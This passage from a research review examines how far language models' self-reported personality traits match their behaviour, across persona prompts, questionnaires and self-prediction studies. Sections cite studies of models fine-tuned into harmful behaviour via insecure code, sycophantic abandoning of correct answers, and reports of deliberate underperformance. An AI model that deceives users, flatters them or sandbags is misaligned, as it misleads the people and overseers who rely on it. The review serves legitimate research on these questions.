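Pass rates do not show how large the margins were, and readers cannot calculate them because the appendix omits the different-trait correlations that serve as the baseline. It also omits Campbell and Fiske's fourth requirement, a consistent pattern of correlations among the traits.

### Agreement with outside annotations

Visitors' votes on the Personality Database provide a reference that does not come from the model. Across the 75 well-known figures, the votes had an average correlation of 0.62 with self-report, 0.57 with scenario choices and 0.52 with open answers. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty. The 95% interval for self-reported assertiveness, for example, is 0.30 to 0.65.

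The votes are a rough standard. They cover only the Big Five, so Zhang and colleagues used the extraversion score for assertiveness and the openness score for both curiosity and imagination. A Big Five score needed only five votes to count, although the researchers chose figures with many votes.

The average of 0.62 also combines very different prompts. One of the five kinds of prompt states the character's traits, taken from the same votes, and self-report under that prompt correlated with those votes at 0.95. The correlation was only about 0.30 when the model had to work from dialogue. In a separate comparison for dialogue prompts, the correlations were 0.41 for self-report, 0.44 for scenario choices and 0.38 for open answers, so self-report had no clear advantage.

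Self-report and behaviour still agreed closely under those prompts. With raw dialogue, self-reports correlated with scenario choices at 0.81 for the real figures and 0.68 for the fictional ones. The model apparently infers the speaker's traits and applies them consistently, even where they differ from how the public sees the character.

### How openly the prompt states the traits

The next table compares the five prompts. The correlations are calculated across the six traits of each persona, then averaged over personas, models and the two behavioural measures. Length is in tokens, the units of text a model processes, most of which are shorter than a word.

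| Prompt contains | Average length | Self-report and behaviour | Votes and behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and stated traits | 364 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Name only | 29 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Encyclopaedia text without the name | 11,683 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Description written from dialogue | 590 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Raw dialogue without the name | 2,325 | 0.74 | 0.52 |

Agreement depends much more on how explicit the prompt is than on how long it is. The encyclopaedia text is about 400 times as long as the name-only prompt but produces less agreement. A famous name probably conveys the character's traits by itself, because the model has read so much about the character. Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, found some direct evidence of this when they hid characters' names but kept their profiles. GPT-4o's average score for staying in character fell from 2.88 to 2.79 out of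 5. The changes for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B were smaller and not significant.

The effect of stating traits is clearest for creative imagination. Its self-report and scenario-choice scores correlated at 0.91 across personas when the prompt stated the traits, and at 0.48 to 0.59 under the other four prompts.

In WildChat and LMSYS, the alternatives to raw dialogue were descriptions and profiles that GPT-5.5 wrote from the chat. These usually raised agreement, for example from 0.74 to as much as 0.88 for Hy3-preview on WildChat. They also made the four models more alike. Two of the profile formats follow a scheme from *Know You First and Be You Better* (2025) that includes the Big Five, so those personas may also have included explicit traits, in this case guessed by GPT-5.5. Model-written descriptions can even resemble the test, as *The Personality Trap* (2026) found when personas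 generated from questionnaire scores closely mirrored some of the questionnaire's items.

More explicit profiles did not always improve agreement. For productiveness in LMSYS, the correlation between self-report and scenario choices was 0.66 with raw dialogue but only 0.41 and 0.43 with the two profile formats.

Correlations across one persona's traits can overstate agreement between self-report and behaviour. If nearly every character is more curious than volatile, any character's self-report will resemble any other character's behaviour. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* (Allik, Borkenau and colleagues, 2015) separates this shared average profile from what is distinctive about a person. Standardising each trait removes the shared profile. If each person's profile is then standardised too, average agreement across traits equals average agreement across people.

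Zhang and colleagues checked for the problem by comparing each persona's behaviour with all 75 self-reports. The persona's own self-report was the closest match 15% of the time for scenario choices and 10% for open answers, against 1.3% by chance. They write in their main text that behaviour fits a persona's own self-report better than any other, but this was true in only a minority of cases. Still, a persona's own self-report ranked on average among the closest 14% for scenario choices and the closest 20% for open answers, so the agreement is partly specific to the persona.

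### The persona text as a common cause

All three methods draw on the same persona text, which alone could make the scores agree, just as the prompt could in the social media test by Serapio-García and colleagues. The prompt with stated traits allows the same rough check. The votes behind the stated traits correlate with self-report at 0.95 and with behaviour at 0.89. If the votes were the only link between self-report and behaviour, the two should correlate at about 0.95 × 0.89 = 0.85. The observed correlation is 0.92. The comparison is inexact because the first figure is calculated across personas and the other two across traits, but the stated traits could account for most of the agreement.

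The model can also contribute a style of its own. If it treats blunt speech as a sign of both disrespect and quick temper, it will apply that stereotype in the questionnaire, the scenarios and the stories, and the scores will agree even if the stereotype is wrong. Such a style can pass the matrix tests because it affects some traits and not others. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that neither the matrix nor the matching test can separate agreement specific to the persona from a style shared by the model. They present their measure as a way to compare prompts, not as a measure of accuracy.

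They suggest taking the self-report from a different model. The existing answers would be enough, since all four models played the same personas from the same texts. A researcher could correlate GLM-5.1's self-reports with gpt-oss-120b's choices and see how far agreement falls. Any remaining agreement would come from the text or from stereotypes that both models share.

This is strong evidence that current models can turn a text into a distinct character and portray it consistently in three formats, which is useful to people who build simulators. Like the earlier persona experiments, this one compares characters rather than the models that play them.

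### Wording that names the behaviour

Personas changed self-reports but hardly changed behaviour in the tasks used by Han and colleagues and by Kocielnik and colleagues, so a persona does not guarantee agreement. Agreement depends partly on how the persona is worded. Song and colleagues' study of everyday replies used personas that gave demographic details but no traits. The questionnaire answers shifted in ways that fitted those demographics, but the reply probabilities did not shift in any coherent direction.

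Broad trait statements can affect behaviour, but less precisely than statements about the behaviour itself. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), Big Five statements moved a fitted measure of risk-taking between 0.07 and 0.92, while statements about the specific behaviour moved it between 0.00 and 1.35. The Big Five statements also changed how the agents learned during the task, which they were not meant to do.

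Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, tested whether a persona's behaviour carries over from one task to another. They built three investigation games with the same structure, about a disease, a computer fault and a theft. In each, the agent could read documents, talk to people, run tests and move around. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did.

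One persona's behaviour carried over between games better than most. Its description, "strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion", points directly to talking. When Wang and colleagues rewrote it in abstract terms, such as "dialogic sense-making", the average correlation between the persona's behaviour in different games, relative to other personas, fell from 0.22 to 0.01. For a second persona, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.37. The abstract version of the first description is also much harder to understand, so the loss of concrete words may not be the only cause. Even with the original wording, the first persona behaved inconsistently between the disease and computer games (−0.23).

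Zhang and colleagues' scenarios and open prompts target the same six traits as their questionnaire, so a persona has ample opportunity to show those traits. A simulator whose task is to get a computer fixed may show them much less.

### Consistent personas and real people

A simulated user can be consistent and still be a poor copy of the person it represents. Zhang and colleagues compared individual personas in the Personality Database set, leaving out the two prompts that reveal the name. Personas whose behaviour matched their self-report more closely also tended to match the votes more closely, but the correlation was only 0.22 when each comparison used a different behavioural measure. Ranking the five kinds of prompt by internal consistency gives the same order as ranking them by agreement with the votes, but consistency is a weak guide to an individual persona's accuracy.

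In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) compared simulated answers with those of the real people being simulated. They subtracted the average human answer to each question, so that a model could not score well just by knowing what most people say. Across 18 studies, GPT-4.1's answers explained 0.1% of the remaining variation with an empty persona, 2.2% with demographic details and 4.4% with a full record of the person's earlier surveys. The last figure is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.21.

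Random variation in people's answers does not explain the poor result. In a second dataset, where people answered the same questions twice, 61% of the variation around the average answer was stable, and the model explained about 5%. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the average answer to each question for everyone was more accurate than simulating each person.

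## Competing explanations of the weak agreement

Language models' questionnaire scores usually agree only weakly with their behaviour when researchers compare different models, or runs of one model without a detailed character. The agreement can be close when one model plays many characters. Researchers have proposed four explanations for the weak agreement, and more than one may be right.

| Explanation | Result that would count against it |
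|---|---|
| The questionnaires are unsuitable | Agreement stays weak when the questions are specific and suit language models |
| Training shapes self-description and action separately | Training that targets only behaviour changes self-description by a matching amount |
| Models lack the traits that the questionnaires name | Models differ on those traits consistently across tasks |
| Weak agreement is normal | Models agree less with their own behaviour than people do on the same tests |

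### Unsuitable questionnaires

Critics of the questionnaires say that the items are too broad to predict a particular choice, that psychologists wrote them for people, and that models answer them with large response biases. Kocielnik and colleagues argue the first point most fully. Big Five items leave out context on purpose, so if they fail to predict play in one card game, the cause could be the questionnaire or the model. When Kocielnik and colleagues asked models about specific intentions, the answers agreed with behaviour about as well as people's do, but for most models only within one conversation.

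Some questionnaire items make little sense for a chatbot, such as "I leave my belongings around" (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026, *LLMs Aren't Human*). A few months later, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026, *Personality Without Persons?*) assessed whether the items of five Big Five questionnaires suited language models. Items adapted for models could reach an acceptable standard, while the original items did not. The researchers then gave the best questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models made up only 3% of the variance in scores, and four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92.

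More suitable items therefore did not produce five separate traits. The questionnaire may still be partly at fault, because socially desirable responding could make four traits correlate however well the items suit a model. But *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also cites a study of 25 models by Contreras (2026), which used a questionnaire written specifically for language models and still found a gap between self-report and behaviour.

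If broad questions were the main cause of the weak agreement, agreement should be strong when the questions are as specific as possible. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with nine behavioural evaluations. In each, they measured how often a model showed a behaviour in each of many conditions. For sycophancy, they measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back, treating each exam subject as a condition. They then asked the model to predict its own rates and correlated the predictions with the measured rates across conditions.

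The average correlation between self-reports and behaviour was 0.04 when the model saw only a description of the situation. It rose to 0.24 when the model could read the exact test questions, which was typically about a quarter of the maximum that noise in the measured rates would have allowed. No questionnaire item could match the behaviour more closely than the test question itself, so poorly matched items can explain only part of the weak agreement. A general preference for high or low numbers cannot explain the result, because uniform shifts do not affect correlations.

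### Separate training of self-description and action

Han and colleagues argue that alignment training makes a model's self-reports more plausible without linking them to its behavior. They compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned versions' self-reports showed higher openness and agreeableness and lower neuroticism, and their self-regulation scores were related to the Big Five traits in a more human-like way. These more orderly profiles still did not predict the models' choices in the tasks.

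Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model asked about itself may describe AI assistants in general, because models learn from a great deal of text about AI assistants and nothing in their usual training rewards them for keeping track of their own tendencies. To test this, they asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" and also used other models as predictors.

| Prediction | Correlation with the model's measured rates |
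|---|---|
| About itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| About AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| About itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| About AI agents in general, from the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' predictions about themselves, from the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking about AI agents in general predicted behaviour at least as well as asking about the model itself. The last two rows have an advantage, because averaging over several models removes noise. A fairer test compares one model's predictions with its own behaviour and with that of each of the other models. The correlation was 0.27 for its own behaviour and 0.25 for the other models' behaviour, so the predictions were barely more accurate for the model that made them.

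The word "you" mainly changed how high or low the models' answers were. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models working from a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were not detectably better than smaller models at reporting on themselves, although the data could not rule out a small advantage.

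Models may still have a little knowledge specific to themselves. After the researchers accounted for other models' behaviour, predictions from the exact test questions still had a partial correlation of 0.12 with the model's own rates. The study also did not test whether models know if they give in to users more than other models do, because its correlations concern only the situations in which a model gives in. A model could know how it compares with others without knowing which exam subjects it gives in on most. The task records in the AgentHabit study address overall habits more directly, and there too, models' self-reports matched other models' behaviour almost as well as their own.

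### Dispositions trained into a model

Training a model to act differently can change how it describes itself, so self-description is not completely separate from action. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrow set of examples) to prefer risky options. When asked about their attitude to lotteries, the models called it risk-seeking, although the training had never taught them to describe themselves.

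*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter version by Plunkett and colleagues. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions using random weights for the attributes of each option, and the models could report those weights without seeing their own choices. Because the weights were random, a model could not get them right by describing a typical AI assistant.

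*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of Betley and colleagues' experiments with open-weight models. After a very small adjustment to one layer, the models described the trained behaviour in 100% of answers for risky choices and 85% for insecure code. In a game where the model tries to get another player to say a secret word, the figures were 66% for one word and 56% for another. Adding a single steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's internal activity had nearly the same effect. When the researchers swapped the vectors from the risk and code experiments, the scores were only 10% to 22%, so the training had not created a general ability to describe behaviour.

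One of the test questions was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" A vector that favours anything to do with risk would make a model both choose risky lotteries and answer "risk". Self-report and behaviour would then share a cause, and the self-report would be useful even if the model had not examined its own tendencies.

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, either of which can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations. They then made the models less harmful by training them again on correct answers or secure code. The scores below are averages from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

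| Stage | Behaviour, trivia | Self-rating, trivia | Behaviour, code | Self-rating, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| After harmful training | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After corrective training | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across the 15 versions of the models, self-ratings and behaviour had a rank correlation of 0.79, which is strong evidence that the two are not completely separate. However, a model trained to answer trivia questions wrongly might also give the wrong answer when asked whether it is good or evil. This objection is weaker for the models trained on code, whose self-ratings followed their behaviour closely.

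In the trivia models, corrective training reversed about 80% of the rise in self-ratings but less than half of the rise in harmful behaviour. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, because the behavioural score used the most harmful of ten responses to each prompt.

Other experiments have found much poorer self-reports. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to leave five ingredients, including garlic and butter, out of its dishes. The share of dishes with none of the five rose from 4% to about 90%. But when the model was asked to list ingredients that a traditional chef would use but it would avoid, the average number of the five it named fell from 0.48 to 0.16 or 0.07, depending on the training method.

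The training may have suppressed the words themselves, since the model also mentioned the ingredients much less often when asked what a professional chef would use. The model was better at describing particular cases. When asked what it would personally put in a given dish, it correctly predicted whether it would avoid each ingredient 87.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for a guess based on how often it avoided that ingredient overall.

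Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, implanted a wide range of behaviours in models and asked them open questions about unusual habits. Qwen3 models of three sizes described the implanted behaviour less than 10% of the time. The researchers then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on many models with known behaviours to make a model report its own. In tests on behaviours left out of the adapter's training, the largest Qwen3 model described the implanted behaviour 77.3% of the time with the adapter. Information about the behaviour was therefore present in the model, but the model rarely reported it without the adapter.

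The adapter worked less well for behaviours that were already present in the starting model. In a test on two behaviours, it produced correct reports in 8% to 10% of answers when the behaviour was already present, compared with 22% to 26% when the behaviour was added after the adapter's training. It also produced false reports of deliberate underperformance in 15.8% of answers from models that did not have this behaviour, compared with correct reports in 33% of answers from two similar models that did.

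Blandfort and Pawar offer a possible reason for the mixed results. A model can predict its response to one prompt using the same computation that would produce it, but no single computation contains how often the model behaves a certain way across many situations. The steering vectors may be an exception, because a vector that is always present also affects the model while it answers questions about itself. Dispositions that form throughout training may be less concentrated. This would explain why models can describe some implanted habits well and their ordinary habits badly, but it is still a conjecture.

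Training a model to predict itself has also had mixed results. The models in *Looking Inward* (2024) learned to predict properties of their own responses better than other models trained on the same data, and they adjusted their predictions when their behaviour changed. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour rates. Self-prediction improved for the behaviours in the records, but the improvement did not carry over broadly to other evaluations. The training also changed the recorded behaviours, so the models were partly describing how they had behaved before it.

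### Traits that models may not have

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Salaudeen et al., 2025) argues that treating a model's score on a human test as strong evidence of a human-like trait is an ontological error, a mistake about what kind of thing is being measured. The paper compares this to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

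Their argument starts with how psychologists give a score its meaning. Psychologists begin with a theory of how people differ and write items for a particular group, such as English-speaking adults. They test on a sample from that group whether the items vary together as the theory predicts, and only then use the scores to predict behaviour. A language model does not belong to the group, so these checks do not cover it. Sühr and colleagues express the relation between an answer and a trait as

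answer to item i = aᵢ + λᵢ × trait + noise

where aᵢ is the item's baseline and λᵢ, its loading, is how strongly the answer depends on the trait. A test has measurement invariance if the items work the same way in different groups. Suppose that answers to "I am outgoing" depend on extraversion in people but mostly on a preference for high numbers in models. The loading on extraversion would then differ, and a score of 4 would mean different things in the two groups.

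Even if the loadings were equal, a trait that summarises human behaviour might not summarise the behaviour of models, which have no bodies and act in different settings. Sühr and colleagues also warn against reading much into human-looking averages. A respondent who gives the same answer to every item on a balanced five-point questionnaire scores 3, which is within the range of average human scores on the questionnaire they discuss (2.89 to 3.66).

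Nobody can prove that models lack personality. Researchers can only test whether the theory of human personality explains models' answers as well as it explains people's. In most of these tests, including one on 244 models, it explained the answers of models in their default state less well.

In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn and colleagues compare the evidence with six features of a human personality trait. A trait is internal, stable over time and consistent across situations. It also distinguishes individuals, influences behaviour and usefully summarises it. They conclude that models fully meet none of these criteria. However, they describe the evidence on stability over time as inconclusive and the evidence on behaviour as mixed, so their conclusion rests partly on missing evidence. If weak agreement with behaviour is one reason for saying that models lack a trait, the lack of that trait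 cannot independently explain the weak agreement.

The 3% figure from the 244 models supports this position only under some interpretations. If the other 97% were differences between runs, the correlation between a single score and a perfect measure of the model could be no higher than √0.03 = 0.17. Averaging 100 runs would raise that limit to 0.87, so the trait could exist but be hard to measure. If instead most of the 97% came from differences between traits that nearly all models share, such as high agreeableness and low neuroticism, more runs would not help, because the models would have very similar profiles.

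### Stable traits derived from behaviour

Zierahn and colleagues suggest that models may have stable characteristics of their own, such as how strictly they follow instructions. They therefore do not hold the strongest version of this view, that models have no lasting tendencies at all. Two studies from 2026 provide evidence for such characteristics.

Zhao and colleagues started with published records of agents at work instead of a list of human traits. They sampled 27,803 of 345,667 records, covering 80 models and 12 kinds of task. For each record, they calculated 318 features of the agent's actions and language, such as how often it planned or how many positive words it used. After adjusting for the task and for the software that connects the model to its tools, they kept the 79 features that were repeatable within a task, carried over to other tasks and distinguished between models. Factor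 analysis grouped these into six traits.

| Trait | What a high-scoring model does |
|---|---|
| Planful | States what it will do next at almost every step |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just observed before acting |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes |
| Responsible | Uses words such as "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" |
| Energetic | Describes its own checks, with positive interjections |
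| Absolutist | Uses many negations and words such as "always" |

The features are stable partly because the researchers discarded unstable ones. They also set a modest threshold for consistency, an average correlation of 0.3 between tasks. Still, a quarter of the features passed all three tests, which would be very unlikely if models had no lasting differences.

Zhao and colleagues matched four of the traits with the Big Five: planful and deliberate with conscientiousness, responsible with agreeableness, and energetic with extraversion. The highest correlation with self-report in the expected direction was 0.12, between planful and conscientiousness. The published p-value implies a sample of about 65 models, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.13 to 0.35.

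However, the matches are loose. "Responsible" is mainly about pronouns and courtesy, and newer models score much lower on it (a correlation of −0.68 with release date). A model can cooperate well without writing "please" in its working notes. The weak correlations could therefore mean that models describe themselves inaccurately, or that the questionnaire and the records measure different things.

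To check whether behaviour in their scenarios was repeatable, Liu and colleagues split the scenarios in half and found that a model's profiles in the two halves correlated at 0.93. Questionnaire scores for the same tendencies differed from the behavioural scores by 22.7 percentage points on average. The gap was widest for acting rashly when upset, where models often reported more impulsiveness than they showed.

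The profiles changed with the setting, and correlations between a model's profiles in different settings averaged 0.76. They were highest between two kinds of advice (0.89) and lower between first-person choices and tasks (0.63). These correlations were calculated across the 20 tendencies within each model, so a profile common to all models could raise them. Liu and colleagues also found directions in the models' internal activity that they could use to push behaviour towards either option in new scenarios. This suggests that something inside the models controls these choices, but does not show that it also causes the differences between models.

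Together, the two studies make it unlikely that models lack lasting tendencies, but the Big Five may still not describe how models differ.

### Weak agreement as the normal result

The fourth explanation is that a correlation of 0.10 in language models is ordinary by human standards and needs little explanation. Questionnaires and laboratory tasks also agree weakly in people, and few psychologists would conclude from this that people have no traits.

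Most studies have too few models to reject the explanation that traits and behaviour correlate about as weakly in models as in people. A study needs about 194 independent respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.20, but many comparisons have 14 to 56 models. Papers also differ on the human benchmark. Kocielnik and colleagues say that correlations between traits and behaviour in people rarely exceed 0.20, while Zhao and colleagues put them at around 0.30, though both cite the psychologist Walter Mischel. The interval of −0.13 to 0.35 for planful and conscientiousness includes both figures.

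But agreement is not always weak in people. On tasks that Yang and colleagues developed with human participants, questionnaires and behaviour agreed moderately in people but, on average, not at all across 14 models. The comparison is somewhat unfair to models because the tasks were selected for working in people, but it is closer than a comparison with unrelated human research.

Noise is also a less convincing explanation for models than for people. Zhao and colleagues averaged each model's behaviour over many tasks, and their highest correlation in the expected direction was still only 0.12. The comparison with people also doesn't explain why a model's predictions about itself fit other models almost as well. Such correlations are normally weak, which is a good reason not to overinterpret a single null result, but this does not explain the whole pattern.

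### The effect of the population and its range

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in what counts as a respondent. In an invented example, researchers measure the caution of four models on a scale from 1 to 5 while each model plays a reckless character, no character and a careful character in turn. Each cell of the data set gives the self-report first and then the behavioural score.

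| Model | Reckless character | No character | Careful character |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3 / 1.3 | 2.8 / 2.8 | 4.3 / 4.3 |
| B | 1.3 / 1.7 | 2.8 / 3.2 | 4.3 / 4.7 |
| C | 1.7 / 1.3 | 3.2 / 2.8 | 4.7 / 4.3 |
| D | 1.7 / 1.7 | 3.2 / 3.2 | 4.7 / 4.7 |

The correlation between self-report and behaviour is 1 along any row, 0 down any column, and 0.97 over all 12 cells. Models C and D report more caution than A and B, but of C and D, only D acts more cautiously than A.

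The measurements are equally accurate in every cell. Suppose the true level of caution is 1.5 for the reckless character, 3.0 with no character and 4.5 for the careful one, whichever model is used. Every score is then wrong by exactly 0.2. This error hardly matters when comparing characters, which differ by as much as 3 points. But if the models do not differ in caution at all, any difference between their scores is error.

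Real models may differ a little. If errors in the two measures are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 0.2, the expected correlation is

correlation = trait variance ÷ (trait variance + 0.04)

| Standard deviation of true caution | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| 1.22 (as in the 12 cells) | 0.97 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 |

The same two instruments can therefore produce a correlation of 0.97 or 0.20, depending only on how much the respondents differ. Psychologists call this restriction of range.

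The range among default models is narrow for some traits. In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026), nearly all models rated themselves as knowledgeable and competent, while their ratings for attentive, precise and cautious varied more. A questionnaire is unlikely to rank models by competence if they all give the same answer. Harmful fine-tuning widens the range. The correlation of 0.79 that Vaugrante and colleagues found comes from models they had deliberately made very different in harmfulness.

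But the invented table also fits another explanation. Model C always reports more caution than it shows, and B always reports less. If these differences recurred with new questionnaires and tasks, they would be properties of the models rather than measurement errors, and separate influences on self-description and action would better explain the weak agreement. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by repeating both measurements with new material and checking whether each still ranks the models in the same order. Where the behavioural ranking is repeatable, as Zhao and colleagues found for their features, a lack of differences in behaviour cannot explain the weak agreement.

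### Which population answers which question

A developer who reads that self-reports agree with behaviour needs to know whether the study compared the things that matter for the decision.

| Practical question | Respondents to compare |
|---|---|
| Which of several models is the most cautious? | Different models, set up as people will use them |
| Does a persona prompt produce the intended character? | Different personas, played by the model that will use the prompt |
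| In which situations will this model be cautious? | Different situations, with the same model throughout |

The evidence relevant to choosing between models is mostly weak, and correlations across personas cannot replace it. In the invented data, self-reports are useless for choosing between models A to D, even though they agree with behaviour almost perfectly across all 12 cells. The strong agreement that Zhang and colleagues found is relevant to checking a persona if the test resembles the work the persona will do.

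To predict where a model would misbehave, Blandfort and Pawar compared the model's own answers with the average behaviour of other models, which is the right kind of comparison for this purpose. The average was a much better predictor. It is less useful where models differ a lot, as in their evaluations of how agents follow company policy, where almost all of the reliable variation was specific to the model.

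None of these correlations shows how often a model will do something overall. For that, a developer has to compare the predicted rate with one measured in the setting where the model will be used. Developers should test a model on tasks if it will carry out tasks, because the profiles Liu and colleagues obtained from first-person choices only partly matched those from tasks.
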